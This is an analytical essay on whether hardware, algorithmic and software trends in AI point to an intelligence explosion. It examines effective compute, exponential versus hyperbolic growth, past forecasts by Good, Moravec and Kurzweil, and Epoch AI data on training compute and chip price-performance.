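# Do hardware, software and algorithmic trends point to an intelligence explosion?

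## What would it mean for the trends to converge?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI and progress becomes very fast and keeps accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes as its starting point. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", each of which could design a better one again. Present-day versions of the idea start earlier, with AI systems that do part of the research and development (R&D) at an AI company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits the mechanism into two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and the larger workforce then produces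 better AI systems. Older technologies contain similar loops, since engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones, but AI may differ in how much of the work the machines would do.

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on trends in three kinds of progress. Hardware progress supplies more computing power because chips get cheaper per operation and companies buy more of them. Algorithmic progress consists of better architectures, training methods and data, which let a model reach the same result with fewer arithmetic operations. The remaining software progress comes from later training stages, tools that developers build around a finished model, and ordinary engineering. These categories overlap a little. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that software progress might come mostly from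 better data, and less from new algorithms than people usually assume.

Some of these gains apply to different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model predicts the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuations slightly more probable. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from making this stage a million times larger, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

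Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, for instance in mathematics or programming, and a grader (often a program that checks the answer) scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that scored well. This stage produced the "reasoning models" that appeared from late 2024, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

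### Effective compute

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one number by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's definition, which is the increase in scale that would match a model's performance if algorithms had not improved. For example, if a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 operations with the new method counts as 3 × 10^25 operations with the old one.

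If, for illustration, training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year, doubling about every 3.3 months. Starting from 1, it reaches 12 after one year, 144 after two and 1,728 after three. On a logarithmic chart, each 12x increase adds the same height, so the result is a straight line, steeper than the line for either trend alone. The growth rate stays constant for as long as both rates hold, like that of a bank balance at a fixed rate of interest.

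*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, multiplies three estimated annual growth rates: 1.5x for computing per dollar, 2.5x for spending on AI hardware and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25x, which the report rounds down to 10x a year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade if nothing slows. Spending can grow 2.5x a year only while investors are willing and able to supply the money. If it levelled off while the other two rates held, the combined rate would fall to 4.5x a year.

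The product is also only as certain as its least certain factor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that algorithmic gains double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to yearly growth of about 1.8x to 6.3x, so with compute growing at 4x a year, the product could be between 7x and 25x. The factors may also not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured algorithmic gain may be a consequence of larger training runs, in which case a slowdown in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress.

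### Three meanings of "converge"

People who say AI trends are converging may mean that several trends will reach useful thresholds at about the same time. A company will give a researcher's task to an AI system once the system can do the task and costs less than the researcher. If capability and price cross those thresholds in the same year, use could spread abruptly, even though neither trend has changed pace. A falling price alone can greatly widen use. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls 4x a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price falls smoothly, but along the way the job goes from one that a handful of buyers can afford to one that almost everyone can. The effect on the world may be enormous, but it happens only once for each threshold.

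Convergence may also mean that the trends multiply into one quantity, as they do in effective compute. If each trend grows at a constant rate, so does their product, because growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale add. The product's growth rate can keep rising only if at least one component's growth rate keeps rising.

Or they may mean that each trend speeds up the others. Better models help to find better algorithms or design better chips, and these produce better models. If AI assistance in the earlier example lets researchers complete 20% more algorithmic doublings each year than the year before, and compute still grows 4x a year, the combined yearly factor goes from 12 to 15, then 19, then 27. The line on the logarithmic chart then curves upward.

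Only this kind of convergence can yield lasting acceleration from within. An outside push, such as a surge in spending, can make growth accelerate for some years, but only while the push keeps strengthening. For the acceleration to last, the help that the trends give one another has to keep growing, and it has to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out this condition formally. If AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic research once and then improved no further, algorithms would gain 9x a year and effective compute 36x, and the line on the chart would be steeper but still straight.

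Not every trend has to be part of the feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all of the research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without the trends converging, and the reverse is also possible.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

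Exponential growth multiplies a quantity A by the same factor every year, so the speed of growth is proportional to the size already reached (dA/dt = kA). In superexponential growth, the yearly factor itself rises. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme form, in which the quantity would become infinite at a definite date, t*. It is usually written as dA/dt = kA^p with p greater than 1, and when p is 2 the solution has the form 1/(t* − t).

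| Year | Exponential (×2 every year) | Superexponential (×2, then ×3, ×4 …) | Hyperbolic (5 ÷ (5 − year)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

The hyperbola is the slowest of the three for four years. Almost all of its rise comes at the end. It is at around 500 with four days to go, and then it overtakes the other two.

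Ord does not know of anyone in the field who expects a real quantity to become infinite. The hyperbola may fit for a while but must fail before t*. Ord's main point is that even temporary hyperbolic growth is harder to achieve than the usual equation suggests. That equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a new model takes months to design and train. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements, each of finite size, can occur before any given date. The curve then never becomes vertical, however large the improvements are, though growth can still be superexponential.

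In Ray Solomonoff's classic toy model from 1985, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double, first in two years, then in one, then in six months. They fit infinitely many doublings into four years because the model lets the generation time shrink without limit. Ord thinks that if the generation time has a minimum, a plausible path is an ordinary exponential at human speed, then a superexponential stretch while machines take over and the loop shortens, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau. The second phase on its own would look like the start of a hyperbola, so a chart that seems to show a hyperbola may be showing this phase instead. Even without a vertical asymptote, a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

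### A bend without feedback

A chart of a total can curve upward even if its parts grow independently and at constant rates. Suppose one part starts at 100 and doubles every year, while the other starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 210 | 2.1x |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 2.4x |
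| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3.6x |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 11,600 | 6.4x |
| 5 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 103,200 | 8.9x |
| 6 | 6,400 | 1,000,000 | 1,006,400 | 9.8x |

The total grows faster over time because the mix changes. At any moment, its growth rate is the average of the two parts' rates, weighted by each part's share, and the fast part's share rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* gives the same formula for the share of a faster-spreading SARS-CoV-2 variant among all infections. The line for the total bends most sharply when the two parts are equal, here just before year 3. After that it straightens out, and it never gets steeper than the fast part's 10x. Anyone who saw only the total through year 4 might well report superexponential growth and look for a feedback loop.

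Training compute has this structure because it is the sum of pretraining and RL compute. RL started from a small base, so developers could multiply it by 10 or even 100 before they doubled the total, as Ord pointed out in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* considered what would happen if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it did between OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3. RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and after that it could grow no faster than total training compute, which grows about 4x a year.

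When two quantities growing at different rates are added together, the bend in their total can be real and important. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI labour rivals human effort, the growth rate of the total rises sharply, and they argue that this could bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. This rise doesn't require feedback, but it does require that AI labour can substitute for human labour, so that the two add. Without feedback, the total's growth rate levels off at the growth rate of AI labour.

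The history of the world economy is ambiguous in the same way. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted both a sum of four exponentials and a single hyperbola to two million years of estimated world output. The exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, likewise found little support for one long hyperbolic trend and thought a one-off increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution was at least as consistent with the evidence. But a reply to Garfinkel objected, in terms that also apply to Hanson, that a chain of exponentials has many more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola and so should fit better whether or not it is true.

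### Telling one curve from several

Curve fits to AI data are just as unreliable. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to measurements in which the testing organisation METR had seen exponential growth since 2019, and found that the fastest growth had already passed. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence that growth on METR's measure had sped up. Epoch AI's test was sounder because it fitted eight candidate curves to earlier data and scored each one on later data. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the measures that showed acceleration, but several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well.

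Examining the components of the total would give better evidence for a single accelerating curve. A sum of steady trends cannot grow faster than its fastest component, so if the total's yearly growth factor rose above that of every known component, this would count heavily against the steady-trends explanation. So would acceleration within a component, for instance if pretraining efficiency, measured alone, improved faster each year without a matching surge in money or staff. If there is a single accelerating curve, research should also speed up after better AI tools arrive, and most in the kinds of work where the tools help most. If there are several steady trends instead, we would expect a few sharp bends at dates with an obvious cause, such as a new training stage, and straight lines in between.

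Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale of the chart. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A bend that appears on one reasonable scale but not on another is poor evidence of feedback. Ord would also measure the generation time, and suggests that governments might require the leading labs to report it. Even complete measurements would cover only a finite stretch of the curve, and Ord shows that no finite stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's form.

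## Where did the idea of a single accelerating curve come from, and how have its forecasts fared?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He had already called what would follow an "explosion" in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). His argument included no trend line and did not depend on how fast computers were improving at the time.

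But the argument leaves open how much better each machine would be, and how long it would take to design. Suppose the first machine designs one twice as good as itself, the second designs one 1.5 times as good, the third 1.25 times, and the extra gain keeps halving. Capability then levels off at just under five times its starting level, even though every machine designed a better one. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, later recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates, asking how much new ability a machine gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

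Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it did not follow from his feedback argument.

### Hardware as the clock

Later writers based their dates on computer hardware. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because hardware had improved so steadily for decades. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

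Vinge also predicted that if his forecast was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to keep improving it. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept total performance growing by putting more processors on each chip.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, whose function engineers could roughly reproduce. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as fast as a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec checked this against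 the chess computer Deep Blue, which had drawn level with Garry Kasparov using the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth efficient at chess.

Moravec then plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900. The doubling time fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s, so the line curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. He forecast brain-scale home computers before 2030. He argued that AI had progressed slowly because its researchers were stuck on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold in that period, but their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper.

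The estimate of the brain's power was very uncertain. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his own figure in the 1970s was 10^12 operations a second, a hundred times lower. But a hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings, so if computers double in power every year, it moves the forecast date by less than seven years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it builds up over the whole forecast.

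Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard arithmetic operations a second. But creating the software took far more than a brain's worth of hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second more than 6,000 years. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones that would run them, but even such a computer would have needed over six years. Developers trained it faster by paying for thousands of chips to work at once, so the trend in spending mattered as well as the price of computing.

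### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) turned the hardware trend into a general law. He argued that any evolutionary process, from the first cells to modern technology, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. A particular technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, until its potential is exhausted. Another then takes over, and the overall trend continues. Computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil saw similar curves in DNA sequencing, data storage, communications and miniaturisation, and expected the Singularity to emerge as these trends interacted.

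His mathematical model has two main quantities, computing power per dollar (V) and knowledge of how to build computers (W). Power is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending on computers (N), which grows exponentially by assumption, so that dW/dt = C₂NV. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to N and rises for as long as spending does. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution that Kurzweil prints contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponent that grows with t², which is slower than a double exponential, but solving the equations correctly does give one.)

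So the feedback in this model produces only a straight line on a logarithmic chart. All of the upward bend comes from spending, which the model doesn't explain. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much is already known. If ideas get harder to find, growth slows and the bend may disappear.

Kurzweil's choice of technologies is another weak point. According to *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, he cherry-picked them and left out the many that violated his law of accelerating returns.

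He also applied the law to progress in general. He thought its rate was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This figure counts each decade at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate instead rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. The same assumption is a problem when applied to the past, because if the rate had always doubled every decade, half of all progress up to 2000 would have taken place in the 1990s.

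### Kurzweil's forecasts against the record

Kurzweil's version of the single curve is easier to check than most because he gave dates. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | 2010 | About two years late. The fastest machine of late 2010 reached 2.6 × 10^15. |
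| $1,000 buys the same computing power | 2020–2023 | Missed. In 2022 it bought about 400 times less in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or 50 times less in the coarser 8-bit arithmetic that AI can use. |
| Moore's law ends and three-dimensional circuits take over | 2019 | Partly right. Memory makers stack circuits in layers, but processors are still mostly flat, and the number of transistors on a chip is still rising. |
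| Computers read and understand text on their own | 2010s | Right in kind, but two or three years late. |
| Scientists map every neuron and connection in the human brain in detail | 2020s | Far off. Researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. |
| Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain from inside | About 2030 | Not yet due, but no such robots exist. |

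Judging Kurzweil's forecast about reading only by its date gives it too little credit. He expected people to have computers read all of the world's literature and gather knowledge from it, which is a fair description of pretraining. But he thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the design of the human brain, which the companies that built language models did not do.

The hardware misses are more damaging, because the law was supposed to be at its most precise there. Kurzweil's fitted curve has computing power per dollar growing 1.8x a year in 2000 and 2.1x a year by 2023. For recent AI chips, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the actual growth at about 1.35x a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. That is slower than the two-year doubling that Kurzweil reported for 1950 to 1966. The doubling time had shrunk for most of a century, and then it lengthened again. (The curve also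 took a one-off hundredfold gain for granted, on the assumption that future machines would use cheaper, partly analogue circuits.)

His best-known forecast can't be judged yet. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", with the Singularity following by 2045. In February 2025 the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030. If 2029 proves about right, it will be despite the failure of the hardware trend on which he based the forecast. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010, and improvements in chips, at 1.35x a year, account for only a small part of that. Most of the remaining 3.3x comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

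Kurzweil has scored his own predictions as 86% correct, though some independent estimates are much lower, as *Machines of Loving Grace* notes. A single percentage is not very informative, because it gives a safe prediction about portable computers the same weight as a bold one about nanobots.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence for the claim that all of history lies on one accelerating curve is a chart called *Countdown to Singularity*, from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a major event, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools or the invention of the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event on the chart. Both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil took the dates from dozens of scientific papers, an encyclopedia and a computer museum's timeline. The points lie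 close to a straight line that runs from billions of years ago almost to the present. To answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his argument, he drew a similar chart from 15 lists made by other people and again got a straight line.

The main objection is that we should expect a straight line from the way people make such lists, whether or not anything sped up. Suppose someone picks one event for each power of ten, from a billion years ago and 100 million years ago down to 100 and 10 years ago. The wait for the next event is 900 million years after the first event, 90 million years after the second, and 90 years after the event of 100 years ago. Every wait is 90% of the event's age, so the points form a perfectly straight line.

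*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, proves that for any events evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, the gaps between them shrink in proportion to their age. On such a timeline, each event's age is a constant fraction, k, of the age of the one before, so the gap between the two is (1 − k) times the older event's age. List makers plausibly space events this way because they want to cover a very long history and still include recent events that readers care about. Someone in 1600 would have named many great events of the previous century that a list maker today would reduce to "the Reformation". The post tested the proportionality on dates compiled by Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's sources, and found a reasonable fit (R² = 0.7, where 1 would be perfect).

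The historian Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to the same dates and got an R² of 0.999. His equation for the number of milestones per year is

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev thinks it reflects a real regularity in evolution and history, although he expects progress to slow after that date. He points out that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list without knowing of Modis's, and that it gives a date of 2027.

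But the equation describes the same pattern that the selection effect would produce. If the rate is 2.054 divided by the years remaining, the gap between milestones is about half the years remaining, so gaps are again proportional to the distance from a point near the present. The close fit therefore can't distinguish real acceleration from the habits of list makers. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) observed that a straight line is relatively easy to get on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Panov's list doesn't rule out the selection effect either, since two people writing for present-day readers could share the same habits without ever having met. The date also depends on a handful of recent events, because moving it by fifty years barely changes the fit for anything before the Roman Empire.

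The journalist Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied a world-changing invention about once a week. Kurzweil replied that a chart with two logarithmic axes can't validly be extended, and that this one showed only that change had accelerated in the past. That reply is fair, but it means the chart can't support the "countdown" in its title. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Lists actually compiled in 1800 or 1900 would test this properly. If they also pointed to the time they were compiled, the way people select events would explain the pattern.

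### Tests on population and output

Statistics on population and output are better evidence, because nobody has to decide which events were important. They do show long-run acceleration. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years, and the curve goes to infinity on 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, so by that date the curve had been wrong for half a century.

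In a 1998 study of world output, Hanson found that a sum of exponentials fitted better than a hyperbola. He interpreted this as a sequence of separate growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continued, a new mode could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, which is appropriate because there have been just two transitions between modes.

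In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Unlike a smooth hyperbola, the model allows for random shocks, and it can produce exponential or faster growth, depending on the data. Faster-than-exponential growth fit the data better, and in the median simulation output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model would have predicted.

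*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, models an economy in which computing gets cheaper very quickly. If computing can easily replace other inputs, it takes over more and more of production, and growth accelerates. If it can't, the scarce inputs limit growth. The first case should produce faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital, among other signs. Nordhaus looked for these signs, mostly in US data. Most tests were negative, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income was rising, but the indicators moving in the predicted direction would have needed about a century to reach the levels in the model.

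Of these studies, Nordhaus's comes closest to testing the mechanism, because it examines parts of the economy instead of fitting a curve to the total. Its data show that cheap computing alone did not set off an acceleration, but they predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what happens once AI can do research.

### Separate accelerators

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) already treated when hardware would match the brain and how people might create the software as separate questions. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) went further, listing more hardware, better algorithms and massive datasets as distinct accelerators, along with others such as economic incentives. It also listed "speed bumps", such as the end of Moore's law and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. In one of its examples, Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions a second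 to play at Kasparov's level in 1997, and six years later the program Deep Junior did it with a hundredth of that, a gain that a chart of hardware would not show.

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine separate trends of this kind into a forecast of AI research effort, meaning the number of human researchers whose work AI systems could match. Training compute grows about 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, so effective compute grows at least 10x. They assume that developers could use all of this gain to reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, and so run ten times as many copies each year. The stock of chips for running models also grows about 2.5x a year, which brings the growth in research effort to 25x a year. If later training stages and tools add another 3x, as Anthropic has informally estimated, the figure is 75x.

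The claim that AI effort grows hundreds of times faster than human effort comes from comparing annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so the ratio of doubling times is about 80, which is still enormous.

The tenfold fall in running costs is the least certain number. A footnote in the paper derives a weaker relationship, in which halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective compute. A 10x gain in effective compute would then cut costs only 3.2x, and research effort would grow about 8x a year. Price data supports the higher figure, since the price of a fixed level of performance on one broad test fell 500-fold in under three years, or about 10x a year. But some of that fall came from cheaper chips, which the 2.5x growth in hardware may already include.

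The authors do not assume that today's rates will last. They estimate that training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they hit limits such as the supply of electricity, probably within a decade. Their two scenarios for that decade have these average yearly growth rates:

| | Current | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x | 8x |
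| Compute for running models | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | at least 12x | at least 50x |

In the moderate scenario, growth in algorithmic efficiency slows because the paper ties it to training compute at the historical ratio. The rapid scenario differs only in its algorithms, which improve 8x a year because AI systems take over the work of improving them. The paper gives roughly even odds that such a feedback loop would make progress accelerate.

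They estimate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. In their conservative case, training compute stops growing and there is no feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows 5x a year once it matches human effort. If current rates slowed by a factor of 100, research effort would grow 24% a year. That is far faster than it grows now, as they point out, but it amounts to only a ninefold increase over a decade, well short of the 600-fold increase they need. Their forecast therefore depends on AI matching human researchers while the separate trends are still rising fast.

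## How fast is AI hardware improving, and is the pace rising?

Training compute is the fastest-growing of these trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that, for the five largest language models at any time, it has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, but labs disclose little about their newest models, so the data are thin after early 2025.

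As with the longer trend since 2010, better chips account for only a small part of this growth.

### The factors of training compute

A developer can make a training run bigger by using faster chips, using more chips, running them for longer, or keeping them busier. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a run achieves only a fraction of their peak speed, and this fraction is called utilisation. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018.

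| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
| Utilisation | about 1.1x | 1.0x–1.2x |

(The ranges cover 80% of the estimates, or 90% for utilisation, which is known for only 22 models.)

Multiplying the four gives

1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.1 ≈ 4.0

Training compute, measured directly over the same period, grew 4.2x a year, with a range of 3.7x to 4.6x. No large factor seems to be missing, and the small gap is unsurprising because developers disclose different facts about different models.

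Because the factors multiply, their contributions have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, more chips account for 38% of the growth, longer runs for 31%, faster chips for 25% and better utilisation for 7%.

Even the 25% partly reflects higher spending rather than better technology, because faster chips also cost more. Performance per dollar separates the two. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is roughly 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

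### How much of the growth is spending?

The cost of the largest training runs has risen about 3.5x a year, while their compute has risen 5x, so compute per dollar has grown about 1.43x a year (5 ÷ 3.5). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute and more compute per dollar for 22%. If budgets had stayed flat, training compute would have doubled about every two years.

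For the industry as a whole, spending matters less, though still more than technology. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, grows about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute |
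|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 3.5x | 1.43x | 5x |
| All AI chips sold | 1.7x | 1.49x | 2.5x |

The figures in the second row multiply out almost exactly, but this is partly luck, because the hyperscalers also spend on buildings and power supplies and are not the only buyers.

Spending can't grow this fast indefinitely. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of what the world produces. If it kept growing 70% a year while the world economy grew 3%, it would pass 10% of world output in under five years and exceed all of it in a little over nine. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

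### Price-performance and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. Chipmakers have kept up that pace only with ever more research. Moore's law doesn't directly measure price, but it's a useful benchmark for the performance per dollar of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years, so the data are consistent with the Moore's law pace.

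The estimate divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter, across 24 types, by what buyers paid for them. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic doesn't in itself raise a chip's measured performance. This makes the estimate conservative, because a company that moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets roughly twice as many operations from the same chip, though it can't repeat such a switch many times.

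Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. From early 2023 to mid-2024, it grew only 6% a year, because most of the money went to one product line, Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, and performance per dollar grew at a rate of about 2x a year. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

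Plotted alone, those two figures look like a dramatic acceleration because the three years contain only one change of chip generation, which appears as a flat stretch followed by a jump. Over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, the gain was 37-fold, or 1.49x a year, the same as the recent average. That comparison rests on two chips from one company, so the exact match means little, but there is no sign of a faster pace.

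An earlier Epoch AI estimate was lower, at 1.35x a year with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. The two intervals overlap, and the newer estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so the difference is weak evidence of a speed-up. Chip price-performance has probably held at about the Moore's law rate. It has not returned to the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001.

Prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e, a chip that Google designs for its own use, offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, price-performance would make a one-time jump with no change in technology.

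Scarcity can make computing power more expensive even as chips improve. The cost of renting it used to fall about 30% a year, but Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. A lab that rented its chips therefore got less computing power per dollar than it had the previous winter.

### Installed compute

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. It estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running by then. Chipmakers rarely publish exact sales, and most of Epoch's estimates have uncertainty intervals that span a factor of about two.

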